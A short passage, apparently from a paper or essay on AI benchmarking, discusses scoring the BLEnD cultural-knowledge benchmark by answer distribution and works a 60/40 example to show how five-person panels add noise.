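BLEnD could also be scored by distribution without recruiting anyone new, because it kept the number of votes for each answer. Panels of five would make the scores noisy. On a 60/40 question, a model that matched the population perfectly would average about 83% against such panels, while one that always named the majority custom would average 60%. The first model would still score higher, but its lead would be 23 points instead of the 40 it would have against the full population.
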